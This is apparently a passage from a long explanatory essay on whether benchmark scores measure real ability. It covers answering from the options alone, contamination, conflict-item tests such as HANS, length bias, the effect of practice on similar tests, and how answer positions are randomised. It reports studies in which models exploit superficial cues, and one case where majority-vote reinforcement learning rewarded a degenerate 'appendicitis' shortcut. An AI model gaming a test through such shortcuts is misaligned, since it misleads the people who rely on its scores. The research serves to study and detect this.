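Much stronger models than Qwen3-4B can answer from the options alone without special training. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested twelve models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, with and without the question text. Without it, all twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a school science test with four options per question.

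Models' written reasoning shows some of the strategies behind such scores. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to choose among a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle without seeing the question, which asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat). It picked the engine, the correct answer, because the other three belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the bottle.

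Other strategies used real knowledge. A model might reject a food chain because spiders don't eat grass, or work out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the question on ARC, its guess matched the original 83% of the time if it answered correctly and 9% of the time if it didn't.

These strategies are shortcuts only in some tests. If an item asks which of four food chains is correct, the question adds almost nothing to the options, and a model that answers without seeing it has still used the biology under test. But if the test is supposed to show that a model can reason from a stated problem, guessing the problem correctly does not show that ability. The model's written reasoning passed several standard checks but may still not accurately describe how the model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence.

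A model might also remember the options from its training. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, argue that contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, is the main reason models can answer correctly without seeing the question. They tested 17 open models on six benchmarks and then altered the options. Shuffling the options hardly changed scores, with the average on ARC going from 38.4% to 38.2%. But replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions cut Qwen2-72B's score on MMLU from 48.8% to 35.3%. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that models remember particular sets of options.

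They then contaminated models on purpose, training each on 15 subjects of a benchmark and leaving out 15 others. The table shows accuracy without the question, before and after training. CMMLU is a Chinese test similar to MMLU.

| Benchmark and model | Subjects used in training | Subjects left out |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B | 30.8% → 63.1% | 27.7% → 36.5% |
| CMMLU, LLaMA-3-8B | 33.3% → 62.9% | 32.0% → 34.4% |

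This shows that contamination can produce high scores without the question, but not that it produced the scores existing models already had. Swapping the wrong options can't show whether it did, because the swap also destroys any relation among the original four options, like the one that gave away the answers in RAVEN. On MMLU, the model gained 8.8 points on subjects it had not practised, over a quarter of its gain on the others, so some of what it learned carried over to new items.

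In 2024, Balepur and colleagues found no evidence that memory alone explained such scores. They removed everything that distinguished the options, so a model could succeed only by remembering the letter of the right answer. A model that remembered the answer's text instead would have failed their test, so their result doesn't rule out the kind of memory Cao and colleagues have in mind. Both memory and cues probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much each contributes in the models people use.

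### Does a model use the cue when it has the whole question?

A model that scores 50% without the question does not necessarily owe 50 points of its full score to shortcuts. A partial-input test forces the model to do without the question, so it may rely on cues that it would not need if it could read the question. For example, a person who knows that Paris is the capital of France has no need to notice that "Paris" is also the longest option. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that success on partial input shows that a cue exists, not that models use it.

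In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) tried to find out whether language models use the cues in benchmark questions. They trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the answers on 19 benchmarks from features such as single words, word pairs and readability scores. The classifiers could not do legal or causal reasoning, yet on several benchmarks they predicted the answers well above chance. The researchers then checked whether language models did better on the items that the classifiers had got right. Some did, but others showed little difference, and some showed a large difference on benchmarks where the classifiers performed poorly. The researchers call their evidence inconclusive. Even a clear difference could have arisen because the items with cues were also easier.

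Editing an item gives better evidence of whether a model relies on a cue than comparing different items does. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger took items that a model had labelled correctly from partial input, kept that part, and edited the rest so that the correct label changed. The cue in the unchanged part still pointed to the old label, but models trained on full items could override it using the new context. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* covered more tasks and datasets and found that models sometimes relied on the cue, depending on the task and the data.

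The edited items are conflict items, like the trials with the prize in the right-hand box.

### HANS, a test made of conflict items

McCoy and colleagues suspected that language-inference models were judging by shared words. In MNLI, a standard training set with 392,702 examples, they counted 2,419 in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. The hypothesis follows from the premise in 2,158 of these, so a model that always answers "it follows" would be right on 89% of them. They built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether models use this rule or two narrower versions of it.

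| Suspected rule: a premise implies… | Item where the rule works | Conflict item |
|---|---|---|
| any sentence made from its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor → The actor advised the lawyer | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
| any unbroken run of its words | The artist and the student called the judge → The student called the judge | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
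| any complete clause or phrase in it | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

For each rule, the test has 5,000 items where the rule works and 5,000 where it fails. The nouns and verbs are chosen to make every sentence plausible, so that a model can't reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd.

Four models trained on MNLI were almost always right on items where the rules work, but most of their scores on the conflict items were below 10%. If the sentences had merely been hard, the models would have scored near the 50% expected from guessing, so scores this low are good evidence of a systematic mistake in the predicted direction. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on items that swapped subject and object. Other research had found that it could tell subjects from objects, so it seems to have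 had the information and failed to use it.

McCoy and colleagues also checked whether the items were confusing. Online workers got 76% right overall, well below the 92% that the same population had scored on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the workers did about equally well on items where the rules give the right answer (75%) and items where they give the wrong one (77%), so they weren't following the rules.

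The models improved greatly when McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, but they may not have learned to reason about sentences. When the researchers left certain sentence types out of the added examples, BERT handled some of those types well but scored 0% on passive sentences whose hypothesis did follow. The training data included many passives whose hypothesis did not follow, so BERT may have learned that a hypothesis does not follow from a passive sentence.

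### When the longest option wins

Length is a convenient cue for this kind of test because a researcher can lengthen any option. In *Stress Testing Generalization*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o pad the options of MMLU questions, changing "Paris" to "Paris, a city renowned for its art, fashion, and cuisine". They then used the padded version of either the right option or one wrong option. For a model that tends to choose long options, the questions with a padded wrong option are conflict items. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

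| Model | Original options | Right option longer | One wrong option longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.3 | 89.0 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.5 | 85.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.4 | 94.1 | 75.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 76.5 | 87.2 | 70.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.2 | 89.7 | 83.3 |

When a wrong option was made longer, the smallest Qwen model no longer chose the right answer on at least 24% of the questions, while GPT-4o lost only 1.9 points. GPT-4o had access to the right answers while padding the options, so it could have added hints, but a manual check of 100 questions found only one whose meaning had changed.

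The cue may be that one option stands out in length, rather than length as such. Zhao and colleagues also found that models tended to choose the right option when it was the shortest.

Unlike Zhao and colleagues, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) tested reasoning models, in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*. The models, which take pictures as well as text, had to match a photograph to one of four descriptions, for instance of similar birds. OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned before answering. These are the results for birds, in per cent, when the descriptions left out the species names.

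| Model | All options long | All options short | Right short, wrong long | Right long, wrong short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2 | 62.8 | 45.2 | 92.8 |
| o4-mini | 71.7 | 66.0 | 44.3 | 91.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.3 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 80.0 |

Atabuzzaman and colleagues measure the bias relative to the condition in which all options are long. By that standard, all three models are biased, because they do worse when the right option is short. But a short description names only two or three visible features, fewer than a long one, so shortening the right option also removes evidence.

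The condition with all options short is a fairer baseline, because the right option stays short while only the wrong ones get longer. Longer wrong options contain more details that the photograph could contradict, which should help a careful reader. Yet GPT-4o's score fell by 17.7 points and o4-mini's by 21.7, so both probably favour long options, and reasoning did not prevent this in o4-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score did not fall. Its higher score when only the right option is long may come partly from the richer description.

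Models rely more on the length of the options when they have less other information. Adding species names to the options cut the gap between GPT-4o's last two columns from 47.7 points to 15.5. Blurring the photographs had the opposite effect on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When the right option was short and the wrong ones were long, blurring reduced its accuracy from 26.6% to 11.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

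### Balancing the cue away

Conflict items reveal whether a model follows a cue. Pairing each one with an item on which the cue works can also make the cue useless. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) did this with a test in which the system reads a claim and a reason and chooses the assumption that connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

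BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao doubted that it knew enough about the world to do so well. They found that in 64% of the items the word "not" appeared in only one of the two assumptions, and that this assumption was right 61% of the time. A system that followed "not" and guessed on the remaining items would score

0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5 ≈ 57%.

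On the test data, the same calculation gives only 51.5%, so BERT must have combined many cues. When Niven and Kao trained it on the assumptions alone, without the claim or reason, its best run still reached 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim raised it by two. Because these figures add up to 77%, BERT's full score, they concluded that cues accounted for all of it. The sum is weak evidence because it combines the best runs of separately trained models. The median score fell when they added either the reason or the claim.

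The mirrored test is much more convincing. It includes a copy of every item with the claim negated. In the copy claiming that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the two assumptions are unchanged, but the one that was correct is now wrong and the other is correct. A system that looks only at the assumptions will choose the same one both times, so it will be right exactly once in each pair and score 50%, whatever cue it uses. BERT, trained on the original items, averaged 50% on the mirrored test, and its best run reached 53%.

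Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about understanding arguments. The result supports this for a BERT trained on items full of cues, but when they trained it on mirrored items, it scored above chance. They attribute this to cues in the combination of claim and assumption. Mirroring the assumptions doesn't remove those cues, just as testing one sentence at a time couldn't detect Feng and colleagues' code words.

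Other repairs have failed more clearly. In the original TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, picking the odd one out of four options gave a high score. Its makers released a new version with only two options to remove this shortcut, but Chandak and colleagues' model scored 83% on that version without seeing the questions. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. Without the passage, models that are only prompted do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but after training, the same small model scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

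Cao and colleagues propose deleting every item that models can answer without the question. They shuffle an item's options four times and flag the item if a model picks the right answer at least twice. A model that guesses at random will meet that threshold 26% of the time. If a flag from any one of 17 models is enough to delete an item, and the models guess independently, fewer than 1% of the items will remain, even on a test with no cues. Real models tend to agree with one another, so more items would remain in practice, but the deleted items would still include many that models got right by luck.

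Correcting the model's answers instead of the items has a similar drawback. Atabuzzaman and colleagues adjusted Qwen2.5-VL-7B's preferences to offset how likely the model found each description without the photograph. Its accuracy on birds rose from 26.6% to 46.5% when the right option was short, but fell from 93.4% to 74.5% when the right option was long.

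## How does practice on similar tests raise a score?

Practice on similar tests can raise a score even when the answer positions are balanced and the wording contains no clues to the answer. Researchers can look for positional patterns and surface cues in the test itself by rearranging the options or removing the question, but practice happens earlier, in training that outsiders usually can't inspect.

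### Three degrees of exposure

A test might include the item "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many are left?" (The answer is 66.) During training, a model may have seen this exact item, seen other items of the same type, or only practiced the procedure.

| What the training contained | What the model can then do | Would a text search of the training data find it? |
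|---|---|---|
| The item itself | Recall "66" without calculating | Often, if the wording is the same |
| Items of the same type, such as 9 boxes of 6 pens with 20 sold | Follow a familiar recipe: multiply, then subtract | No |
| Only the procedure, such as questions on other subjects that also ask for a number on the last line | Recognise what the test wants and answer in a form the grader accepts | No |

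Only training on the item itself counts as contamination. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) describes practice that prepares a model for a test without using its items as "training on the test task", and does not classify it as misconduct. A developer may add questions and answers to the pretraining text, or try several mixtures of training data and keep the one with the best benchmark scores. Choosing a mixture this way can prepare a model for a test even if nobody meant to include practice material.

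Remembering an item helps only with that item. Learning a recipe for solving a type of item helps with every item of that type, and familiarity with a test procedure helps with every test that uses it. These broader effects may explain why the models that Cao and colleagues deliberately contaminated also improved somewhat on subjects they had not practised.

### What a text search can find

The usual check for contamination searches the training data for a long run of words from a test item. This requires access to the data, which many developers keep private, and it misses translated or paraphrased copies of the item. Searching for shorter runs catches more copies but also produces more false matches, since a phrase like "How many are left?" must appear in many unrelated arithmetic problems.

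No search setting solves the problem of similar items. The baker item and the pens item share a solution but hardly any text. A search loose enough to link them would also flag much of school mathematics, which a model is supposed to learn.

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on tests published before and after its training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models often did better on datasets that were already public when the models were trained. This comparison doesn't require access to the training data, but the older and newer tests must be equally hard. It also can't detect practice on a type of item, because such practice raises both scores.

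### Harlow's monkeys

Harry Harlow showed in *The Formation of Learning Sets* (1949) that practice can help even when every problem is new. In each problem, a monkey chose between two objects, only one of which had food under it. Harlow varied which side the objects were on and used a new pair for each of several hundred problems.

On the first trial of a problem, a monkey could only guess. But that one result was enough to solve the problem, because the monkey could choose the same object again if it had found food there and switch to the other if it hadn't. Early in the series, the monkeys needed many trials to settle on the right object. By the end, they chose it on the second trial about 97% of the time.

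A search for repeated objects would have found none, yet an experienced monkey would have easily beaten an equally able beginner. Harlow called this effect "learning to learn". The monkeys had learned a sound rule for using evidence, so it would be odd to call it cheating. But a researcher who compared the two animals on the last few problems without knowing their histories might conclude that the experienced one was much cleverer.

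### Are newer models better, or better prepared?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues looked for the same effect in 56 base models, which have been pretrained but not yet fine-tuned into assistants. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They are old by now, so the results aren't direct evidence about current systems, but the method is still useful.

The team divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, because around then developers' reports began to describe practices that might amount to training on the test task. Moving the date by a few months did not change the findings. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems.

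Newer models often have more training behind them, so a fair comparison has to allow for compute, the amount of calculation that went into pretraining. The team fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy.
- C is its pretraining compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.
- cₑ is the point on the log C scale where models start to do better than guessing. Below it, the first term is zero.
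- α is the gain in accuracy for each further unit of log C.
- N is 1 for a model trained after November 2023 and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- r is the chance level, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

The estimates of θ were over 7 percentage points on MMLU and over 19 on GSM8K. Taken at face value, these estimates would mean that developers had found a much better way to turn compute into knowledge and reasoning.

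The team then gave all 56 models the same practice. For MMLU, they fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. After this practice, θ was small and not statistically significant on either test. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and some older models that had scored at chance gained 10 points or more.

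It may seem strange that more practice can cancel an advantage gained by practice. It works if the benefit levels off. Suppose practice of amount p adds G(1 − e^(−p/s)) points, so that no amount of it can add more than G, and s sets how quickly the gain levels off. A model with practice p leads an unpractised but otherwise equal model by that amount. If both receive further practice q, the lead becomes

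G(1 − e^(−(p+q)/s)) − G(1 − e^(−q/s)) = e^(−q/s) × (original lead).

When q is three times s, a 19-point lead shrinks to about 1 point. If the benefit of practice never levelled off, equal practice would leave the lead unchanged. This is why Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues insist on a "sufficient" amount of it.

They also created the gap deliberately by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice material. The copies outscored the untouched originals by slightly more than the newer models had. Further practice for both groups removed the lead again.

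### The same questions in another format

The most convincing experiment changed only the test procedure. Researchers usually ran ARC (the school science test) and HellaSwag without showing the model a list of options. They measured the probability the model assigned to each option as a continuation of the question, and counted the most probable one as its answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran both tests this way, then in the style of MMLU, with four lettered options to choose from. They also ran MMLU without the list.

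| Test | Procedure | Newer models' lead at equal compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Lettered options | Over 7 points |
| MMLU | Probability of each option's text | Small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag | Probability of each option's text | Small, not significant |
| ARC and HellaSwag | Lettered options | About as large as on MMLU |
| ARC and HellaSwag, after equal practice | Lettered options | No significant lead |

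The newer models evidently led on ARC because they were better at choosing a letter, not because they knew more science than the older ones. Contamination with MMLU items could not have produced that lead, and practice on the general multiple-choice material prepared for MMLU removed the lead on both ARC and HellaSwag.

Position bias may be part of the explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that smaller models are especially prone to answer "A". A model that always answers "A" scores about 25% on a balanced test however much it knows, and practice with lettered options could make its score better reflect its knowledge.

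The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics problems probably teaches some mathematics as well as familiarity with the test. The older models may have caught up partly by gaining an ability that the newer ones already had. The experiment shows that task-specific training could account for the 19 points, but not how many of those points reflected a real difference in mathematical skill when the models were first tested.

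Unequal practice also distorted rankings. After the adjustment, models moved an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, and one model moved 21 places. Before the adjustment, every Pythia model scored at chance, so larger models seemed no better than smaller ones. With equal practice, Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 all improved with compute at about the same rate.

### Does the effect persist in reasoning models?

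Models trained specifically to reason pose the same problem, because their training often uses mathematics questions much like those in the tests. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compares base models with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the published scores of the fine-tuned versions were 27 points higher on average.

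Wang and Heckel gave all the models equal practice through reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They first trained each model on a single problem with a known answer, then on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The model answered each test question 32 times, and they rewarded the answers that matched the majority.

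After this practice, the 27-point gap almost disappeared. A small Llama model's score changed even more on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its published score was 0.6%, compared with 50.0% for a fine-tuned version. After practice, the two scored 40.5% and 46.3%. Because the original model could reach 40% with one worked answer to learn from, it must already have been capable of a good deal of mathematics when it scored 0.6%.

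Wang and Heckel checked whether training on test questions without the answers amounts to contamination. They split MATH500 in half, trained models on one half and tested them on both. The models did almost as well on the half they hadn't seen.

The paper concludes that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the "before" scores came from other teams' papers, so differences in test conditions may have contributed to the gap. Second, the base models might have caught up because reinforcement learning improved their reasoning. This is less of a concern here than in the GSM8K experiment, because one answer and a majority vote can't teach much new mathematics. It seems more likely that the practice helped the models use abilities they already had.

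The DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned from solutions written by a much stronger model, still kept a consistent lead after all the models had practised. Their training seems to have given them something the others could not pick up as easily. Equal practice can therefore separate gains that are easy to reproduce from those that are harder to reproduce.

### Practising one order too often

Researchers have to guess what a commercial model's training contained. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* by training small networks from scratch and controlling exactly what they practiced. The task was transitive inference, which means concluding that A ranks above C because A ranks above B and B ranks above C.

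Each training trial gave a network eight comparisons, in scrambled order, that together ranked nine items. The network then had to pick the higher-ranked of two items. A code at the start of the trial determined the ranking. One code always came with the same ranking, and Russin and colleagues varied the share of trials that used it from 1% to 100%, with 20% in the main experiment. Most training trials also included worked reasoning steps, so the networks could learn to follow the comparisons.

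A network could then answer questions under the frequent code by using either the stated comparisons or the ranking it had learned in practice. To see which it used, the researchers tested it with comparisons that matched, reversed or shuffled that ranking. They counted an answer as right if it followed from the stated comparisons. The last two columns describe questions about items that were not neighbours in the stated ranking.

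| Stated comparisons | Score from memory alone | Networks answering at once | Networks after reasoning steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the practised ranking | 100% | Close to 100% | Still high |
| Reverse it | 0% | Below 50% | Recovered |
| Shuffle it | 50% | About 50% | Recovered |

(Memory alone would score 50% on the shuffled rankings because the researchers made half of the questions agree with the practised ranking.)

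A test that used only the practised ranking would have given the networks nearly full marks without showing how they answered. The reversed items are conflict items, and they show that the networks' immediate answers relied heavily on memory. They also show that the same networks could reason from the comparisons when allowed intermediate steps. The networks needed more steps for items further apart in the ranking.

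The more often a network had practised the fixed ranking, the more strongly this pulled its immediate answers away from the stated comparisons. Networks that practised only the fixed ranking never learned to overcome this pull, even when nearly all their training trials included worked reasoning. The reasoning in those trials had always led to an answer they could have remembered.

Surprisingly little variety was enough to prevent this. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks on 100 rankings whose frequencies fell off at different rates. Over a broad middle range of rates, the networks did well both at remembering common rankings and at working out new ones. By the researchers' formula, the most common ranking would have made up about 61% of the training at one end of that range and 92% at the other.

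### People take the same shortcut

Russin and colleagues ran a similar test on 40 adults, but gave everyone the same amount of practice. The participants learned which of two pictured objects some aliens preferred. They practised on a single ranking of seven objects for 100 trials. The screen showed clues from which they could work out the answer on 90 trials, and grey boxes hid the clues on the other 10.

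At first the participants got 53% of the hidden-clue trials right, about chance. By the end of practice they got 86%, so they had memorised the ranking even though they seldom needed to. They also came to depend less on the clues. Early on, they made more mistakes when the clues required more steps, but later the number of steps hardly affected their accuracy.

The researchers then reversed the clues. The participants followed the new clues on 72.5% of trials and gave the practised answer on the rest. Some of those practised answers may have been reasoning errors, since with only two options a failed inference can't be distinguished from a remembered answer. The instructions had also emphasised the clues, which probably reduced the effect of practice. Participants differed widely, with 15 of the 40 following the new clues at least 90% of the time.

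Everyday knowledge can interfere in the same way. In a second experiment, 50 adults read statements that ranked animals by weight in a shuffled order, such as "a dog is heavier than a horse." For animals two or more places apart, they got 83–87% right when the correct answer agreed with the real world, but only 56–61% when it did not.

Russin and colleagues also gave such reversed rankings to 22 open language models with up to 70 billion parameters, and told them to use only the stated comparisons. Five real-world rankings, such as countries by population, made 110 combinations of model and ranking. In 81 of these, the models did better when the comparisons matched the facts than when they reversed them. Longer written reasoning raised accuracy on the reversed comparisons in 98 of the 110, so it weakens this shortcut but doesn't always remove it.

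### Signs of practice in ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI, which is unrelated to the ARC science test, was designed to make practice of little use. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles private, so a model can't have memorised the answers to those from a public source.

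A model can become familiar with a type of test by practising on similar ones. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes that the reasoning performance of leading models still depends on how much relevant knowledge they have, and that this leads to "new forms of benchmark contamination". It also discusses knowledge-dependent overfitting, in which a model adapts too closely to one kind of test.

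People see ARC puzzles in colour, but a language model usually receives a grid of digits, each standing for a colour under a convention specific to ARC. According to second-hand accounts of the 2025 results analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, one leading model used the right colours in its written reasoning. If the prompt did not supply the convention, the model must have learned it from ARC material during training.

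That would be good evidence that the model knew the format, but much weaker evidence that it had seen the private puzzles, because ARC's organisers publish many practice puzzles and people discuss them online by colour. The colour names also don't show how many points the familiarity added. The familiarity was clearly not enough to solve the test at that stage, because the best verified commercial model in those results, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version. The next version, ARC-AGI-3, changes the procedure as well as the puzzles.

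### Is practice a legitimate way to learn?

Students practise on old exam papers, and few people think this makes their results worthless. A model that gets better at solving problems by practising on similar ones has learned something, as Harlow's monkeys had. On this view, correcting for practice penalises developers for teaching their models well.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues accept most of this. They compare training on the test task to training at altitude before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers did not ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

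Whether practice spoils a result depends on what someone wants to claim. If a company needs a model to answer school mathematics questions, and the test contains a fair sample of them, how the model became good at them doesn't matter. The unadjusted score is the better guide because it describes the model the company will use. But if the claim is that one model reasons better than another, unequal practice is a confound. If the claim is that a model can handle kinds of problems it hasn't met before, giving every model equal practice doesn't help, because the problems are then familiar to all of them.

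A test can also measure the effect of practice itself. *GDPevo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 groups of business tasks, each governed by invented company rules that a model could not know in advance. An agent, a model that can use tools to carry out tasks, worked through five practice tasks and then five new ones that combined the same rules differently. Practice raised accuracy by up to 16.4 points. The size of the gain depends partly on the design, because Zhou and colleagues kept only groups in which practice had helped a trial agent by roughly 10 to 30 points.

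Their results also suggest that skill at one type of task may not carry over to others. Agents that practised with the correct answers did best on new tasks from the same group, but what they learned could lower their scores in other groups. What agents learned from the scores of their own attempts transferred more reliably. The gain from practice is real in both cases, but measuring how general it is requires tests on other kinds of task.

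### Where equal practice falls short

To give every model in a comparison equal practice, a researcher must retrain each one. This is possible with open models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers of closed models generally let outsiders send prompts but keep control of training, so the method is hardest to apply to many of the models people most want to compare.

Worked examples in the prompt are too weak to substitute for practice on similar tests. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave every model five examples with each question, and the newer models still led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

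Suitable practice material may not exist, particularly in specialised fields. The choice of material also affects the result. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned the same small model on 1,000 examples from each of four mathematics collections, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. A comparison of two models after such practice could depend on which collection suits which model.

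Wang and Heckel's own method needs only one labelled example, but its majority vote rewards agreement, whether or not the answer is right. When they skipped the first stage on a test of medical diagnosis, one model learned a new shortcut, answering "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, and scored 25.0%. With both stages, practice raised Gemma-3-1B's score on the same test from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%. Wang and Heckel also warn that a majority vote is unsuitable for tasks such as writing code, where agreement between answers is a poor sign of correctness.

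Equal practice also does not remove contamination. If one model has memorised a tenth of a test's items, it keeps most of its advantage when every model gets the same practice on other items. To detect the memorisation, a researcher has to change the items themselves, for instance by changing the number of trays in the baker question to 13.

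## What does randomising every trial remove, and how is it done?

A tester can randomise the position of the right answer just by changing the prompt, whereas equal practice requires retraining. In per-trial randomisation, the tester draws the value of a variable, such as the answer's position, independently on every trial. Li and colleagues kept the right answer in one position for a whole run to expose position bias. A tester randomises so that a preference for option A does not raise the score on average.

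### The condition

Suppose each trial has K options. The placement is safe if, for every place j,

P(right answer at j | the item's content, its other cues, all earlier trials) = 1/K.

Any rule that uses only positions and earlier trials then has a 1/K chance of being right, so its expected score is no better than random guessing, just as always choosing A gained nothing on a balanced test.

A tester can leave the prize's location predictable in several ways. Independent draws with uneven odds reward a system for always choosing the likelier place. A tester who puts the prize on the left whenever the clue is long may use both sides equally often, but the system can then infer the side from the clue's length. If the draw depends on earlier trials, a system that remembers them can use them to predict the location.

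A random number generator should set the order of the options, because language models that write multiple-choice questions do not spread the right answers evenly across positions. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), all ten models tested on knowledge questions departed significantly from an even spread, including two that reason before answering. If a model writes the test, a program should reorder the options afterwards.

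### When one shuffle is not enough

The two-box game could be played in sessions of 20 rounds, with the system shown after each round which box held the prize. If the tester tosses a coin before each session to choose the prize's side and leaves it there throughout, the prize is on the left half the time over many sessions, so counting left and right placements reveals no problem. But a system that follows the rule "repeat what won, otherwise switch" has to guess only in the first round, so its expected score is (0.5 + 19)/20 = 97.5%. If the tester tosses the coin before every round instead, the same rule has an expected score of 50%.

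If the same random list of sides is reused in every session, the system can learn it. In *Cognitive Abilities in Malawi Cichlids (Pseudotropheus sp.)*, researchers rotated four preset sequences so that their fish could not memorise one and anticipate the next side. A published benchmark with a fixed option order has the same weakness, since the order and the answer letters can both end up in training data.

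One shuffle can be enough when the system has no access to earlier trials. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) sent each question in a separate request, so a model could not follow a pattern from one question to the next. Worked examples in the prompt, games with several rounds and agents that keep notes all give the system a history in which it could find a pattern. In the NonsenseQA runs, five examples were enough to have a large effect.

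### Gellermann's series

Independent draws have a drawback in short experiments. In ten random trials with two sides, an animal that strictly alternates will be right at least seven times in

(120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1,024 ≈ 17%

of series. Researchers often take 70% correct as the sign that an animal has learned a task, so this is a serious risk. Over 100 trials, the chance of alternating to 70% falls to about 1 in 25,000.

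Gellermann (1933), in *Chance orders of alternating stimuli in visual discrimination experiments*, proposed using only series that meet five criteria. Jadoul, Duengen and Ravignani (2023), in *PyGellermann*, extended the criteria to series of other lengths and wrote a program that generates them. The table's examples of excluded series come from *PyGellermann*, where A and B stand for the two sides.

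| Constraint on ten trials | What it blocks | A series it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Five As and five Bs | Gaining by always choosing one side | ABBAABABAA (six As) |
| At most three in a row | A long run that rewards a side habit | BAAAABBBAB (four As in a row) |
| At least two of each in each half | A side habit that pays for half the session | AAABABBBAB (one B in the first half) |
| At most five changes of side | Cues from the changes themselves | ABABBBAABA (six changes) |
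| About 50% right for single or double alternation | Gaining by answering ABAB… or AABB… | ABBBABAAAB (80% for ABAB…) |

The fourth constraint addresses the worry that the animal might notice whether the experimenter has moved the objects on a given trial or left them alone. Gellermann reasoned that with five changes, the objects would change sides about half the time.

These constraints make the series less random. When each side must win five times out of ten, anyone who has counted the first nine results knows the tenth. A system that always picks the side with more wins left will score, over 2n trials, an average of

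n + ½ × (4ⁿ/C(2n, n) − 1).

That is 65% for ten trials, 59% for 40 and 56% for 100, without looking at the objects at all.

A limit on runs also makes some answers predictable. If the correct side is random except that it can't be the same more than three times in a row, one trial in seven follows a run of three, and its answer is certain. Always picking the side that was not correct last time then scores 6/7 × 1/2 + 1/7 = 57%, while repeating the last correct side scores only 43%. So the limit can make a system without the ability being tested look slightly better or slightly worse than chance, depending on whether it tends to switch sides or repeat them.

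Herrera and Treviño (2015), in *Undesirable Choice Biases with Small Differences in the Spatial Structure*, found the second effect in a simulation. Their artificial agent ignored the objects and favoured the side that had recently been rewarded. It scored about 50% on fully random series, but under some settings it scored 2–3% less on series with the three-in-a-row limit. It also made more long runs of choices on one side, which the limit was supposed to discourage. Herrera and Treviño caution that the result depends on how well their equations describe real animals.

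Some researchers use a stricter limit. In *Superior continuous quantity discrimination in a freshwater turtle*, the larger quantity never appeared on the same side more than twice in a row. If the sides were otherwise random, always choosing the side that was incorrect on the previous trial would score 67%. Gellermann's cap on side changes would limit this strategy to at most five correct choices in the last nine trials of a ten-trial series, so dropping one of his constraints can make another more harmful.

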